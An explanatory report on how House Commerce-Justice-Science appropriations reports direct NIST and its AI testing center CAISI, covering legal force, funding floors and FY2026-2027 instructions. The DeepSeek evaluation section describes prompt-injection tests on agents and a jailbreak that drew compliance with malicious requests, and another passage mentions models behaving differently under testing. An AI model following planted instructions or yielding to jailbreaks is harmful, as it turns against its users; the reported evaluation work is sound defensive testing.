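# What House Commerce-Justice-Science Appropriations Reports Say About Artificial Intelligence

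## What a committee report is and how far it binds an agency

Congress decides each year how much federal agencies may spend, through bills drafted by subcommittees of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees. The House Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (the CJS Subcommittee) writes the bill for the Commerce and Justice Departments, NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and some smaller agencies, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Congress gave these agencies $82.6 billion for fiscal year (FY) 2026 (1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). A committee report accompanies the bill. In it, the committee goes through the agencies one at a time and explains how it wants the money used,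 now including instructions about artificial intelligence.

Many of the AI instructions go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. NIST publishes methods and guidance that others may adopt, but it does not regulate AI companies. Its best-known AI publication is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. NIST also houses the government's center for testing advanced AI models. The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

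Only the bill becomes law, so a sentence in the report that "directs" NIST to do something has much less legal force than the same sentence in the bill. However, an agency head who treated it as optional would soon face objections from the appropriators who set the agency's budget.

### From House report to spending plan

An instruction normally passes through four documents and can change considerably along the way. One FY2026 instruction to NSF began in the House Appropriations Committee's report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (H. Rept. 119-272, 12 September 2025). The committee directed NSF to give priority to research that serves national security, naming AI and quantum computing. It also encouraged NSF to work more with private companies through its Technology, Innovation and Partnerships Directorate, which Congress created in 2022 to move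 research into commercial use.

The Senate Appropriations Committee had already filed its own report, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), on 17 July. The committee also supported the new directorate, but reminded NSF that the directorate's success would depend on basic research across all disciplines. In its *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), which lobbies for research funding, interprets that reminder as a warning not to fund the new directorate at the expense of the others.

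In January 2026, House and Senate negotiators set out the final terms in a joint explanatory statement, the document that accompanies an agreement between the two chambers. They did not change the House sentence about AI and quantum computing, but they also directed NSF to spread its research money equitably and not to cut any directorate by more than 5 percent from its FY2024 level. NSF may therefore favor AI only with the money left after every directorate receives at least 95 percent of its FY2024 level.

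The last document is the agency's spending plan, in which NSF has to turn all this into dollar amounts. The House Appropriations Committee's FY2026 bill requires agencies to submit such plans for the committee's review. Committee staff can then compare what the agency intends with what the committee asked for.

### Directs, urges, encourages

Appropriators choose their verbs with some care. They use "directs" to instruct an agency to act, often by a deadline. They use "urges" to press the agency to act and "encourages" to suggest that it do so, but neither is an instruction. This ranking is a convention that agencies learn from practice.

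In H. Rept. 119-272, the committee directed, urged and encouraged agencies to act. It directed the International Trade Administration to count the Chinese solar panels stored in the United States and report within 90 days, and encouraged the same agency to consult tomato growers about antidumping remedies. In a single sentence, it urged the departments to save on printing and directed them to report within 60 days on the steps they had taken. An agency could ignore the urging, but it would have to explain itself in its own report. A directive can also leave an agency leeway, as when the committee told the trade agency to enforce a rule against stockpiling solar panels "to the extent possible."

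In funding instructions, "up to" sets a maximum, so an agency can spend nothing and stay within it, while "no less than" sets a minimum. The invented instruction below, about a method for testing speech transcription software, shows how much discretion each wording would leave NIST.

| Invented wording | What NIST could still decide |
|---|---|
| "The Committee directs NIST to publish, within 180 days of enactment, a method for testing AI transcription software." | The content of the method, but not whether to publish one or when |
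| "The Committee urges NIST to publish a method for testing AI transcription software." | Whether and when to publish, knowing that the committee may ask |
| "The Committee encourages NIST to consider a method for testing AI transcription software." | Nearly everything; an internal meeting would arguably be enough |
| "The agreement provides up to $2,000,000 for testing AI transcription software." | Any amount from zero to $2 million |
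| "The agreement provides no less than $2,000,000 for testing AI transcription software." | Any amount from $2 million upward |
| In the act itself: "*Provided*, That not less than $2,000,000 shall be for testing AI transcription software." | Any amount from $2 million upward, but now as a matter of law |

The last two rows differ only in where the wording appears, which matters more than the choice of verb. The text of the FY2026 act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), sets binding minimums and maximums. At least $16.4 million must go to enforcing trade duties against China, and NIST may spend no more than $5,000 on official receptions. The act sets no such amount for AI under NIST's heading. The $55 million minimum for NIST's AI work, which the newsletter publisher Federal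 Budget IQ quotes in *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, comes from the joint explanatory statement, so it has less legal force than the limit on receptions.

### The legal force of report language

The leading decision on report language is *LTV Aerospace* (1975), which concerned a Navy fighter plane. Congress had given the Navy a lump sum, meaning one amount for a broad purpose that the act did not divide further. In the accompanying conference report, members wrote that the Navy should develop a carrier version of the aircraft the Air Force had picked. The Navy chose a different design, and LTV Aerospace, a losing competitor, protested to the Comptroller General, who heads what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The Comptroller General sided with the Navy. He reasoned that when Congress appropriates a lump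 sum without restricting it in the statute, indications in committee reports of how to spend it create no legal requirement. He added that an agency has a practical duty to respect those indications and risks damaging its relations with Congress if it ignores them.

In a dispute from the same period, a correspondent asked GAO to confirm that the Department of Labor "must" divide a $2.4 billion lump sum as set out only in a Senate report. By the reasoning in *LTV Aerospace*, the department did not have to.

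The Supreme Court adopted the same reasoning in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had closed a program that treated disabled Native American children in the Southwest, and families sued. Congress had known about the program and supported it, but had never mentioned it in an appropriations act. The Court held unanimously that an agency has discretion over how to divide a lump sum, and that courts cannot review its choice under the Administrative Procedure Act. Like the Comptroller General, the justices noted that an agency that disregards what Congress expects may face political consequences.

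GAO's manual still treats the subject this way. Its chapter on lump sums, *Availability of Appropriations* (2006), has a section on restrictions that appear only in legislative history. In a September 2017 notice on the manual's first volume, *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004), GAO confirmed that the 2006 chapter, read with its annual updates, was still the most current available.

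Even so, an agency cannot simply leave its money unspent. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts the withholding of funds that Congress has appropriated. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* covers the Act's rules on cancelling and delaying spending. For NIST, the two bodies of law combine roughly as follows. The FY2026 act gives NIST's main research account $1,249 million and legally ties $405 million of it to a list of local projects. NIST must use the remaining $844 million or so for its research and services, but the account's heading in the act does not divide that money among AI, cybersecurity, quantum measurement and other work. The explanatory statement does, but a court would be very unlikely to enforce its divisions.

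### Why agencies comply anyway

The most obvious reason for agencies to follow a report's instructions is that the same people write next year's bill. President Trump signed the FY2026 act on 23 January 2026, and the House committee filed its FY2027 report on 15 May, less than four months later. An agency that had ignored the January instructions would have been asking the members who wrote them for money.

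Another reason really is law. Section 505 of the CJS act restricts reprogramming, which means moving money from one activity to another within an account. As the House Appropriations Committee summarizes the section, an agency must write to both CJS subcommittees at least 15 days before it does any of the following:

- starts or ends a program
- puts money or staff into something for which Congress denied or restricted funds
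- moves, reorganizes or renames an office
- contracts out work that federal employees now do
- adds more than $500,000 or 10 percent (whichever is less) to a program, or cuts its funding or staff by 10 percent

The change from AISI to CAISI is the kind of event the item on renaming describes. The thresholds can also, oddly, restrict increases more than cuts. If the committees count NIST's AI work as one $55 million program, NIST would have to notify them in writing before adding more than $500,000 to it, but could cut several million dollars without notice, even though any cut would break the floor in the explanatory statement. The section requires notice, not permission, but 15 days gives a subcommittee chairman time to call the agency and object.

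The committee backs the notice rule with a threat. In H. Rept. 119-272 it told agencies that they "shall follow the directions set forth in this bill and this report," and described the reprogramming system as resting on "comity," or mutual respect between the branches. If that respect fails, the committee warned, it may write the details into the statute. Programs would then "become absolutes," and an agency would need a new law to shift money. This is a serious prospect for an agency funded by lump sums, probably more serious than a lawsuit.

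The threat of losing funds works best on an agency whose political leaders want it to have the money, and that assumption has recently seemed less safe. The administration's FY2027 request would cut NIST from $1,847 million to $854 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, so threatening NIST's budget would put little pressure on the administration. Relations between Congress and the administration were already strained before that request. In March 2025 the White House budget office released only $1.44 billion of the $2 billion in CJS money that Congress had labelled as emergency funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). When the House debated the FY2026 act, Grace Meng, the senior Democrat on the CJS Subcommittee, praised it for tightening congressional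 control so that agencies would spend the money as Congress intended.

### Section 4 and the language left alone

Some of that control comes through the explanatory statement. Members of a formal House-Senate conference committee sign a joint explanatory statement. The FY2026 negotiators reached their deal without a conference committee, so section 4 of the act gives their statement the same effect on the allocation of funds "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference." Section 4 does not make the statement law, because a conference committee's statement is not law either.

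Elsewhere in the act, Congress made particular tables in the statement as binding as the act itself. It did this for local projects at NIST. It also did this for $4.86 billion at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which "shall be for the purposes and in the amounts specified" in the statement's tables, according to the text in the Congressional Record.

The negotiators kept some instructions without repeating them. COSSA reports that, under the CJS statement, directives in the House and Senate reports apply to the final agreement unless the statement notes otherwise. Under a similar rule in the statement for a separate financial services bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) a week after the House passed the CJS act, House report language "carries the same weight" as that statement, and agencies should comply with it unless the statement specifically provides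 otherwise.

A House instruction on AI that is missing from the final statement therefore probably still applies, unless contrary wording overrides it. This means that instructions from a closely divided committee can carry over to an act with broad support. The full committee approved the FY2026 House bill by 34 votes to 28, while the final act passed the House by 397 to 28, according to the budget blogger fedbudgetguy in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Democrats celebrated the removal of every partisan policy rider in the House bill, but those riders were provisions of the bill itself, so removing them did not change the instructions in the report. Where the two chambers' reports conflict and the negotiators wrote nothing on the matter, both instructions stand and the agency has to reconcile them.

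### Fiscal years 2021 to 2027

Congress did not follow the full sequence of House report, final statement and regular act in two of the last six completed budget cycles.

| Fiscal year | House report | Final statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | H. Rept. 116-455 (July 2020) | December 2020 | Regular act, Public Law 116-260 (27 December 2020) |
| 2022 | H. Rept. 117-97 (July 2021) | March 2022 | Regular act, Public Law 117-103 (15 March 2022) |
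| 2023 | H. Rept. 117-395 (June 2022) | December 2022 | Regular act, Public Law 117-328 (29 December 2022) |
| 2024 | None | March 2024 | Regular act, Public Law 118-42 (9 March 2024) |
| 2025 | H. Rept. 118-582 (July 2024) | None | Full-year continuing resolution, Public Law 119-4 (15 March 2025) |
| 2026 | H. Rept. 119-272 (12 September 2025) | January 2026 | Regular act, Public Law 119-74 (23 January 2026) |
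| 2027 | H. Rept. 119-652 (15 May 2026) | None yet | Stopgap funding to 11 December 2026 |

For FY2024, the CJS Subcommittee approved a bill, but the full committee never reported it to the House. The negotiators that year had only a Senate committee report.

For FY2025, the House committee filed a report, H. Rept. 118-582, but Congress then passed a full-year continuing resolution instead of a regular act. A continuing resolution is a law that keeps agencies funded at roughly the previous year's level. This one held most CJS accounts at their FY2024 amounts but cut NIST's research account by $223 million, exactly the amount that had gone to local projects the year before. No ordinary joint explanatory statement came with the resolution, so Congress never endorsed the House report or reconciled it with the Senate's. The report's AI instructions therefore had only the political weight the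 committee could give them.

The House Appropriations Committee approved the FY2027 bill on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). Two days later it filed its report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). A Senate draft followed in November. As of 5 December 2026, the agencies are running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December, and the two chambers have not agreed on final terms for the bill. Until they do, the January 2026 statement and the House and Senate directives it left in place are the most recent instructions that both chambers have accepted.

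## Instructions to NIST on risk guidance, standards and testing methods

The AI Risk Management Framework originated partly in report language. The House Appropriations Committee asked NIST for such a framework in its FY2021 report, H. Rept. 116-455 of July 2020. Congress then put a similar instruction into law in section 5301 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021. The section gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework with companies, universities and other agencies. NIST had to cover how to build trustworthy AI systems, assess them and reduce their risks, but it could not require anyone to use particular products.

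When NIST invited public comments in July 2021, it cited both the House report and section 5301, but only the statute legally required it to produce a framework. The House Science Committee (2026) credited the statute for the framework in its charter for a January hearing on the White House's AI plans. NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the two-year deadline.

NIST organized the framework around four activities: govern, map, measure and manage. An agency buying software that ranks benefit claims, for example, would name someone responsible for it (govern), work out whom a wrong ranking could hurt (map), test how often the rankings are wrong and for whom (measure), and decide whether to fix, limit or drop the software (manage). Measuring is the hardest step. NIST acknowledged in the framework that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risks,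 and much of the later report language is about developing such methods.

### The five FY2026 instructions

In H. Rept. 119-272, the House committee gave NIST five instructions on AI research, guidance and standards, and also asked it to evaluate Chinese and American models. The committee attached no dollar amount or deadline to the five instructions. It also didn't require NIST to report on them, so it would have to ask what the agency had done. For quantum research, in the same part of the report, the committee recommended $54 million and asked for a study of public-private partnerships within 120 days.

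**AI Research.** The committee recommended "no less than the fiscal year 2025 level" for NIST's AI research and measurement science. It cited section 10232 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which authorizes NIST's AI work. (An authorization permits a program but does not pay for it.)

The baseline for this floor is unclear. The FY2025 continuing resolution came without an ordinary explanatory statement, so negotiators had not agreed on an AI figure for that year. NIST would have had to add up its own spending and decide what to include, such as whether to count a third of the salary of a cybersecurity researcher who spends a third of her time studying attacks on AI models.

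The floor would also have forced cuts elsewhere in NIST. The House Appropriations Committee recommended $980 million for NIST's main research account, $123 million more than in FY2025, but reserved about $272 million of it for local projects, which the account had not funded the year before. That would have left about $708 million for NIST's own laboratories, 17 percent less than in FY2025 and almost exactly what the administration had requested. If AI research had kept its full FY2025 funding, the whole cut would have fallen on other laboratory work.

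**AI Advancement.** The committee directed NIST to continue developing voluntary standards and testing methods for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation." Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The committee wanted the work to include evaluating models for transparency and developing "AI testing agents," presumably AI systems that test other AI systems. It also wanted NIST to highlight the importance of testing models before release.

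Although the committee used the word "directs," the task is modest. NIST could comply by continuing its existing work and could highlight the importance of testing in a speech. The instruction would matter most if someone tried to shut the work down, because stopping would plainly violate it.

The committee's vocabulary is more surprising. The Commerce Department had dropped "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name in June 2025, yet three months later a Republican-led committee was still using both "alignment" and "safety." The committee knew about the change, since it used the institute's new name elsewhere in the same part of the report. Appropriators draw much of their report language from requests by individual members, so the wording may reflect the interests of one member's office more than a party position. Still, NIST staff who wanted to keep working on alignment could now point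 to an instruction from a Republican-led committee.

**Resources for Federal Agencies Adopting AI Systems.** The committee directed NIST to develop more voluntary guidance for agencies that are adopting AI. In the same sentence, it referred to NIST's authority over Federal Information Processing Standards. Unlike NIST's usual voluntary guidance, these standards are mandatory for most federal agency computer systems once the Secretary of Commerce approves them. It is unclear how far the committee wanted NIST to use this authority for AI, but the committee said any standards should follow existing federal processes and match international standards as far as practicable.

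The committee also encouraged NIST to consider writing a "risk profile" of the AI Risk Management Framework for specific federal systems, but did not require one. A profile adapts the framework to one setting. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024. A profile for software that screens visa applications, for example, could specify which errors to measure and how often to repeat the tests.

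The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. The House committee did not ask for that revision in its instructions to NIST.

**AI Audio Detection and Interoperable AI Standards.** The committee encouraged NIST to support research on detecting AI-generated audio, such as a cloned voice in a fraudulent phone call. It also suggested that NIST consider setting up a center or consortia with universities and industry to develop interoperable AI standards and publish them quickly. Such standards help products from different companies work together. The committee did not require either step, and it offered no staff or money for a new center.

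### The $55 million floor and the laboratory budget

The House had tied its minimum for NIST's AI work to "the fiscal year 2025 level." In the final FY2026 statement, House and Senate negotiators replaced that with a dollar amount. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's "ongoing" AI research and measurement science. The negotiators separately mentioned up to $10 million for work through CAISI. A dollar amount is easier to check, although NIST still has to decide which work counts as AI.

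The negotiators also tried to protect the amounts they had set. According to Federal Budget IQ, they barred agencies from cutting any program listed in the statement without the committees' prior approval. This is stricter than section 505 of the act, which requires 15 days' notice. Agencies also had to submit spending plans by 9 March 2026, 45 days after enactment.

The other four House instructions cover alignment, federal guidance, audio detection and interoperable standards. Under the negotiators' statement in the Congressional Record, these instructions apply for FY2026 even though the statement does not repeat them, unless it or the act specifically provides otherwise.

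The laboratories did much better in the final agreement than in the House bill, but NIST (2026) told its outside advisory panel in March that funding for its own laboratory programs had fallen by $13.25 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee announced that the bill rejected a $150 million cut and provided $1.25 billion for research in fields such as AI and quantum science. That total is $392 million higher than the FY2025 amount, but $405 million of it goes to local projects outside NIST.

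The table separates the laboratories' money from the local projects. The $55 million floor equals about 6.5 percent of the FY2026 laboratory budget.

| NIST's main research account, $ million | Laboratories | Local projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025, enacted | 857.2 | 0 | 857.2 |
| FY2026, administration's request | 708.7 | 0 | 708.7 |
| FY2026, House committee | 708.4 | 271.6 | 980.0 |
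| FY2026, enacted | 843.9 | 405.3 | 1,249.2 |
| FY2027, administration's request | 729.2 | 0 | 729.2 |
| FY2027, House committee | 725.4 | 274.6 | 1,000.0 |

In both years the House committee gave the laboratories slightly less than the administration had requested, then added money for local projects. That extra money would not pay for AI measurement at NIST, though it makes the committee's totals look generous compared with the request.

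### NIST's response so far

NIST's FY2026 spending plan was still under executive branch review when NIST briefed its advisory panel in March. Its slides listed the work it intended to protect that year. AI did not have its own entry, though it probably falls under "critical and emerging technology" measurements and standards. By June, when NIST (2026) presented its plans for FY2027, AI was at the top of the list. These lists indicate NIST's priorities, but not whether it is spending the full $55 million.

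NIST's later work most clearly matches a House instruction on testing before release. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under these agreements, CAISI will evaluate the companies' models before deployment and do research on AI capabilities and security.

There is little basis for crediting the House committee with these agreements. NIST said they built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to reflect directives from the Secretary of Commerce and the White House's AI Action Plan. It had signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, a year before the committee wrote its paragraph. NIST did not mention Congress, but an agency has an obvious reason to credit its own department and the White House, so the omission does not prove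 that the report language had no effect. Still, NIST could easily have made the same agreements without it.

### What the House wants for FY2027

In April 2026, House members wrote to the appropriators about NIST's funding. In the letter, posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), they recalled the $55 million and argued that better ways to measure AI's capabilities and risks would build public trust. They also cited the widespread adoption of the AI Risk Management Framework as evidence that NIST could produce tools organizations use.

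In the draft report that followed, dated 5 May, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) no longer set a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole. The main AI amount for NIST is a maximum of $15 million for CAISI, while quantum research would keep at least its FY2026 funding level. Members could have amended the draft when the committee met to approve the bill on 13 May, so the version filed two days later may differ in places.

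Of the five FY2026 paragraphs, only the one on resources for federal agencies remains. The committee weakened its wording from "directs" to "urges" and now wants NIST to "continue" developing guidance, but it kept the suggestion of a risk profile for federal systems. The committee dropped the paragraphs on AI research funding, alignment and safety testing, audio detection and interoperable standards. A new paragraph on open-source models has "safety" in its heading, but its instructions are about security.

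Some of the new instructions are considerably firmer than the ones they replaced. Under the heading "Lifecycle Security Framework," the committee wrote that NIST "shall create" a voluntary framework within 180 days of enactment. It would have to include guidelines on:

- managing risks in the AI supply chain
- checking that models work as intended
- protecting data and controlling access to it
- monitoring and testing systems continuously

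This is a lot to do in six months, especially since the committee also wants NIST to consult outside groups and base the framework on consensus. Congress gave NIST two years for the AI Risk Management Framework. The new framework would overlap with that one, at least on testing and monitoring, and the committee did not explain how the two should relate. NIST could perhaps save time by writing the new framework as a security supplement to the existing one.

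The same 180-day deadline applies to guidance on open-source AI models, which developers release for others to download and modify. The committee directed NIST to bring interested groups together to examine the security risks of these models, including malicious changes and data leaks. NIST would then have to publish voluntary guidance on how to develop and use them securely. The committee wanted this work to fit the White House's AI Action Plan and to promote responsible use, especially by small and medium-sized businesses.

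In a separate paragraph, the committee also directed NIST to work with the Small Business Administration on resources to help small businesses deal with problems in using AI, and to update those resources at least every two years. It set no deadline for the first version. NIST could "identify" existing material instead of writing its own, which would cost much less.

On agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, the committee went back to encouraging NIST. It wanted the agency to keep working toward consensus on how to document, test and evaluate such systems, because it considered the lack of clear, agreed standards a barrier to adoption by government and business. It also supported standards for particular sectors. The committee's aim here was wider adoption, whereas its FY2026 paragraph on alignment emphasized testing before release. The methods could be similar,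 because a business deciding whether to let an AI agent handle its invoices needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes.

NIST would have to do all this with a smaller laboratory budget. House Appropriations Committee Democrats say NIST research would get $725 million, excluding community projects, which is $119 million, or 14 percent, below FY2026. The committee did not set aside separate funds for the open-source guidance or the small-business resources. If NIST kept spending $55 million on AI, that would be about 7.6 percent of the laboratory budget, and other research would have to shrink by more than 14 percent on average.

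The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own FY2027 bill on 12 November. The opening summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST, NSF and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration as a way to make the country more competitive, but it sets no amount or task for NIST. The House draft contains no minimum for NIST's AI research, so a minimum for FY2027 would have to come from the Senate's detailed instructions or from the negotiators who write the final statement.

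## Money and tasks for the AI Safety Institute and CAISI

NIST funds CAISI from its main research account. The FY2026 act has no separate line for the center, so the amount intended for it appears only in the explanatory statement. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the center received $10 million in FY2026, the same as in each of the two previous years.

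Funding was level, but the circumstances differed each year. FY2024 was the institute's first year. For FY2025 the two chambers never agreed on an amount for the institute, so NIST had to decide how much of its lump sum to spend there. For FY2026 the negotiators agreed on an amount, but only as a maximum. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* is more exact than FedScoop on this point, saying that Congress appropriated "up to $10 million."

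Because CAISI's funding is set at "up to $10 million," NIST could spend nothing on it and still comply. The $55 million minimum for NIST's AI research doesn't guarantee CAISI any money, because NIST could meet it entirely with work in its other laboratories. The negotiators also barred agencies from cutting listed programs without approval, but it is hard to say what counts as a cut to "up to $10 million," since spending $6 million is still within the terms.

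In its FY2026 report, the House Appropriations Committee recommended a firmer figure for NIST's research on critical and emerging technologies than for CAISI. It recommended $11 million for the research and, a few paragraphs later, "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

### Six tasks for $10 million

The House committee put its FY2026 instructions to CAISI under the heading "Evaluation of Chinese and U.S. AI Capabilities." It wanted the center to use the money to assess what the most advanced Chinese and American AI systems could do that mattered for national security. It directed NIST to:

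- measure the capabilities of frontier Chinese models
- benchmark Chinese models against American ones
- detect vulnerabilities in advanced AI models
- estimate the gap between Chinese and American progress at the frontier
- estimate the likely and plausible future capabilities of Chinese AI
- assess Chinese attempts to exploit American models to advance China's own AI

The first three are ordinary work for a testing center. CAISI can run a Chinese and an American model on the same programming problems, with the same tools and time limits, and compare the scores. It can also attack both models and record how often the attacks work.

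Estimating the gap between Chinese and American models takes more judgment. It is often expressed in time. If a Chinese model released in June solves 60 percent of a set of problems, and the first American model to reach 60 percent came out the previous November, the gap on that test is seven months. Another test may give three months or twelve, and a developer can narrow the measured gap by training a model on problems much like those in the test. American companies may also have stronger models that they have not released, in which case comparing public models understates the American lead.

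The last two tasks require more than testing. A forecast of Chinese capabilities depends on, among other things, how many advanced chips Chinese companies can obtain. To detect the exploitation of American models, CAISI would probably need help from the companies that run them. One form of exploitation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The evidence is largely in the stronger model's usage records, which might show thousands of accounts sending similar questions. CAISI cannot see these records unless the company shares them.

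The committee set no deadline for any of the six tasks, but it did set one for a related report. Within 90 days of enactment, NIST was to describe the resources, staffing and operational capability it would need to conduct national security evaluations of Chinese models and to compare American models with Chinese ones. The national security evaluations would also cover models "used by entities under the control of the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Read literally, that could include an American open-source model running at a Chinese state company.

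The report was to go to three House committees: Appropriations, Energy and Commerce, and the select committee that studies competition with China. The list did not include the House Science Committee, which later wrote the main bill on CAISI's future.

### What the final wording changed

In January 2026, House and Senate negotiators kept the $10 million but changed its purpose. The House committee had tied the money to national security evaluations of Chinese and American AI systems. The final statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides up to $10 million to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI "to advance AI research, standards, and testing."

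The final wording lets CAISI spend the money on a much wider range of work. Under the House wording, NIST would have had trouble using the $10 million to study how to measure the reliability of AI agents that book travel, because that has little to do with national security or China. The study clearly qualifies under the final wording, as do voluntary testing standards and research on how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

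It is less clear whether the six tasks still applied. House instructions carry over to the final agreement unless the statement provides otherwise, and the new purpose does not conflict with the six tasks, since evaluating a Chinese model is a form of testing. On this reading, CAISI still had to carry out the tasks but could spend part of the $10 million on other work.

The House committee's six tasks still seem to apply, because negotiators who wanted to cancel six explicit instructions could have done so in a sentence. But there is a reasonable argument that the negotiators dropped them. The committee introduced the tasks with the words "In undertaking this assessment," meaning the national security assessment that the $10 million was to fund. The negotiators replaced that purpose with a general one, which could mean they dropped both the assessment and its tasks. A NIST official who wanted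 to do only some of the six could reasonably cite that change.

The reporting duty is easier to defend because the committee gave it a separate sentence with its own deadline and recipients, and because NIST could describe the staff it would need for evaluations regardless of how it spent the $10 million. fedbudgetguy dates the president's signature to 23 January 2026, which would make the report due on 23 April.

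The report would have been useful in the debate that followed. In late June, two months after it was due, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the House Science Committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much money CAISI needed. His remark does not prove that NIST missed the deadline, because NIST owed the report to other committees. The report also would have covered only the work on Chinese and American models, while Obernolte was discussing a longer list of duties.

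### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI was already evaluating Chinese models before the final statement existed. On 30 September 2025, it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models for others to download. CAISI compared them with four American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

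The security results were more lopsided. CAISI built AI agents on the models and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents were working with. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These results are for 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of the gap today.

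The White House's AI Action Plan is a better explanation for CAISI's evaluation than the House committee's report, although the evaluation closely matches the committee's first three tasks and gives some basis for the fourth. The plan came out in July 2025. The committee filed its report on 12 September, only 18 days before CAISI published, and testing seven models on 19 benchmarks and writing up the results would normally take longer than that.

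The content of the evaluation also suggests that CAISI was following the Action Plan. CAISI measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as the American ones. The Action Plan recommended evaluations of this kind, whereas none of the six House tasks mentions propaganda or censorship.

The House paragraph could still have mattered later. A White House plan provides no funding, and a new president can quickly abandon it. If CAISI's leaders had wanted to stop comparing Chinese and American models in the spring of 2026, they would have had to explain that to the House appropriators as well as to the White House. But for the DeepSeek evaluation, the committee was asking for something the administration had already decided to do.

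### A higher maximum for FY2027

In its draft FY2027 report, the House Appropriations Committee raised the maximum for CAISI to $15 million. The money is for AI research, standards development and testing, which is close to the purpose the negotiators chose for FY2026. The committee dropped the paragraph on Chinese and American capabilities, including its six tasks and the report on resources.

China remains an implicit concern in the committee's instruction that NIST use part of the $15 million for grants on AI chip security. The grants would support research on "hardware security and secure location verification," and NIST would then publish voluntary standards based on the findings.

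Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale, which would help detect chips smuggled into countries where US export rules prohibit them. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key built into its hardware. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. Servers in several places can narrow the area. The method fails if someone can extract the key and answer from another machine, so location verification depends on hardware security.

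The committee did not set a size for the grant program. If NIST put $5 million into it, CAISI would have at most $10 million left for everything else, the same maximum as in FY2026. The center would probably also have more to do. The committee mentioned NIST's work through CAISI in the paragraph that orders a new AI security framework within 180 days, so the center's staff could end up doing much of the drafting.

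The increase would also come out of the smaller laboratory budget that the House committee proposed. When the laboratory budget fell in FY2026, NIST told its advisory panel that it would spread the cut across mission areas not on its priority list. An additional $5 million for CAISI in FY2027 would slightly deepen the cuts to those areas.

The Senate Appropriations Committee does not mention CAISI in the opening summary of its FY2027 statement. The final amount depends on negotiations that were still going on after the November election, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

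### How much money CAISI needs

Almost everyone who has spoken publicly about CAISI's budget in 2026 wants it to be larger. In April, 26 organizations asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its CJS Subcommittee to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, in a letter posted by ARI (2026). The signatories were companies, universities and advocacy groups, including the software company Workday, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They did not name an amount.

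The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee took up in June, would authorize $20 million a year for FY2027 through FY2032.

The bill would turn much of the House appropriators' lapsed China paragraph into legal duties that expire five years after enactment. The center's director would have to evaluate AI systems from the United States and from "foreign adversaries," a legal category that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The director would also compare each side's progress on key capabilities. The Commerce Secretary would report every year on the center's budget, its staffing gaps and the state of international competition, this time to the House Science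 Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

The bill would make some of the tasks broader or looser. The appropriators wanted forecasts of Chinese capabilities, while the bill calls for an assessment of capabilities that AI systems in general could plausibly gain in the coming years. The bill has no direct equivalent of the task on Chinese exploitation of American models. The closest duties are to improve defenses against "model extraction," or copying a model by querying it, and to evaluate malign foreign activity involving AI systems. The director could choose whether to publish any evaluation.

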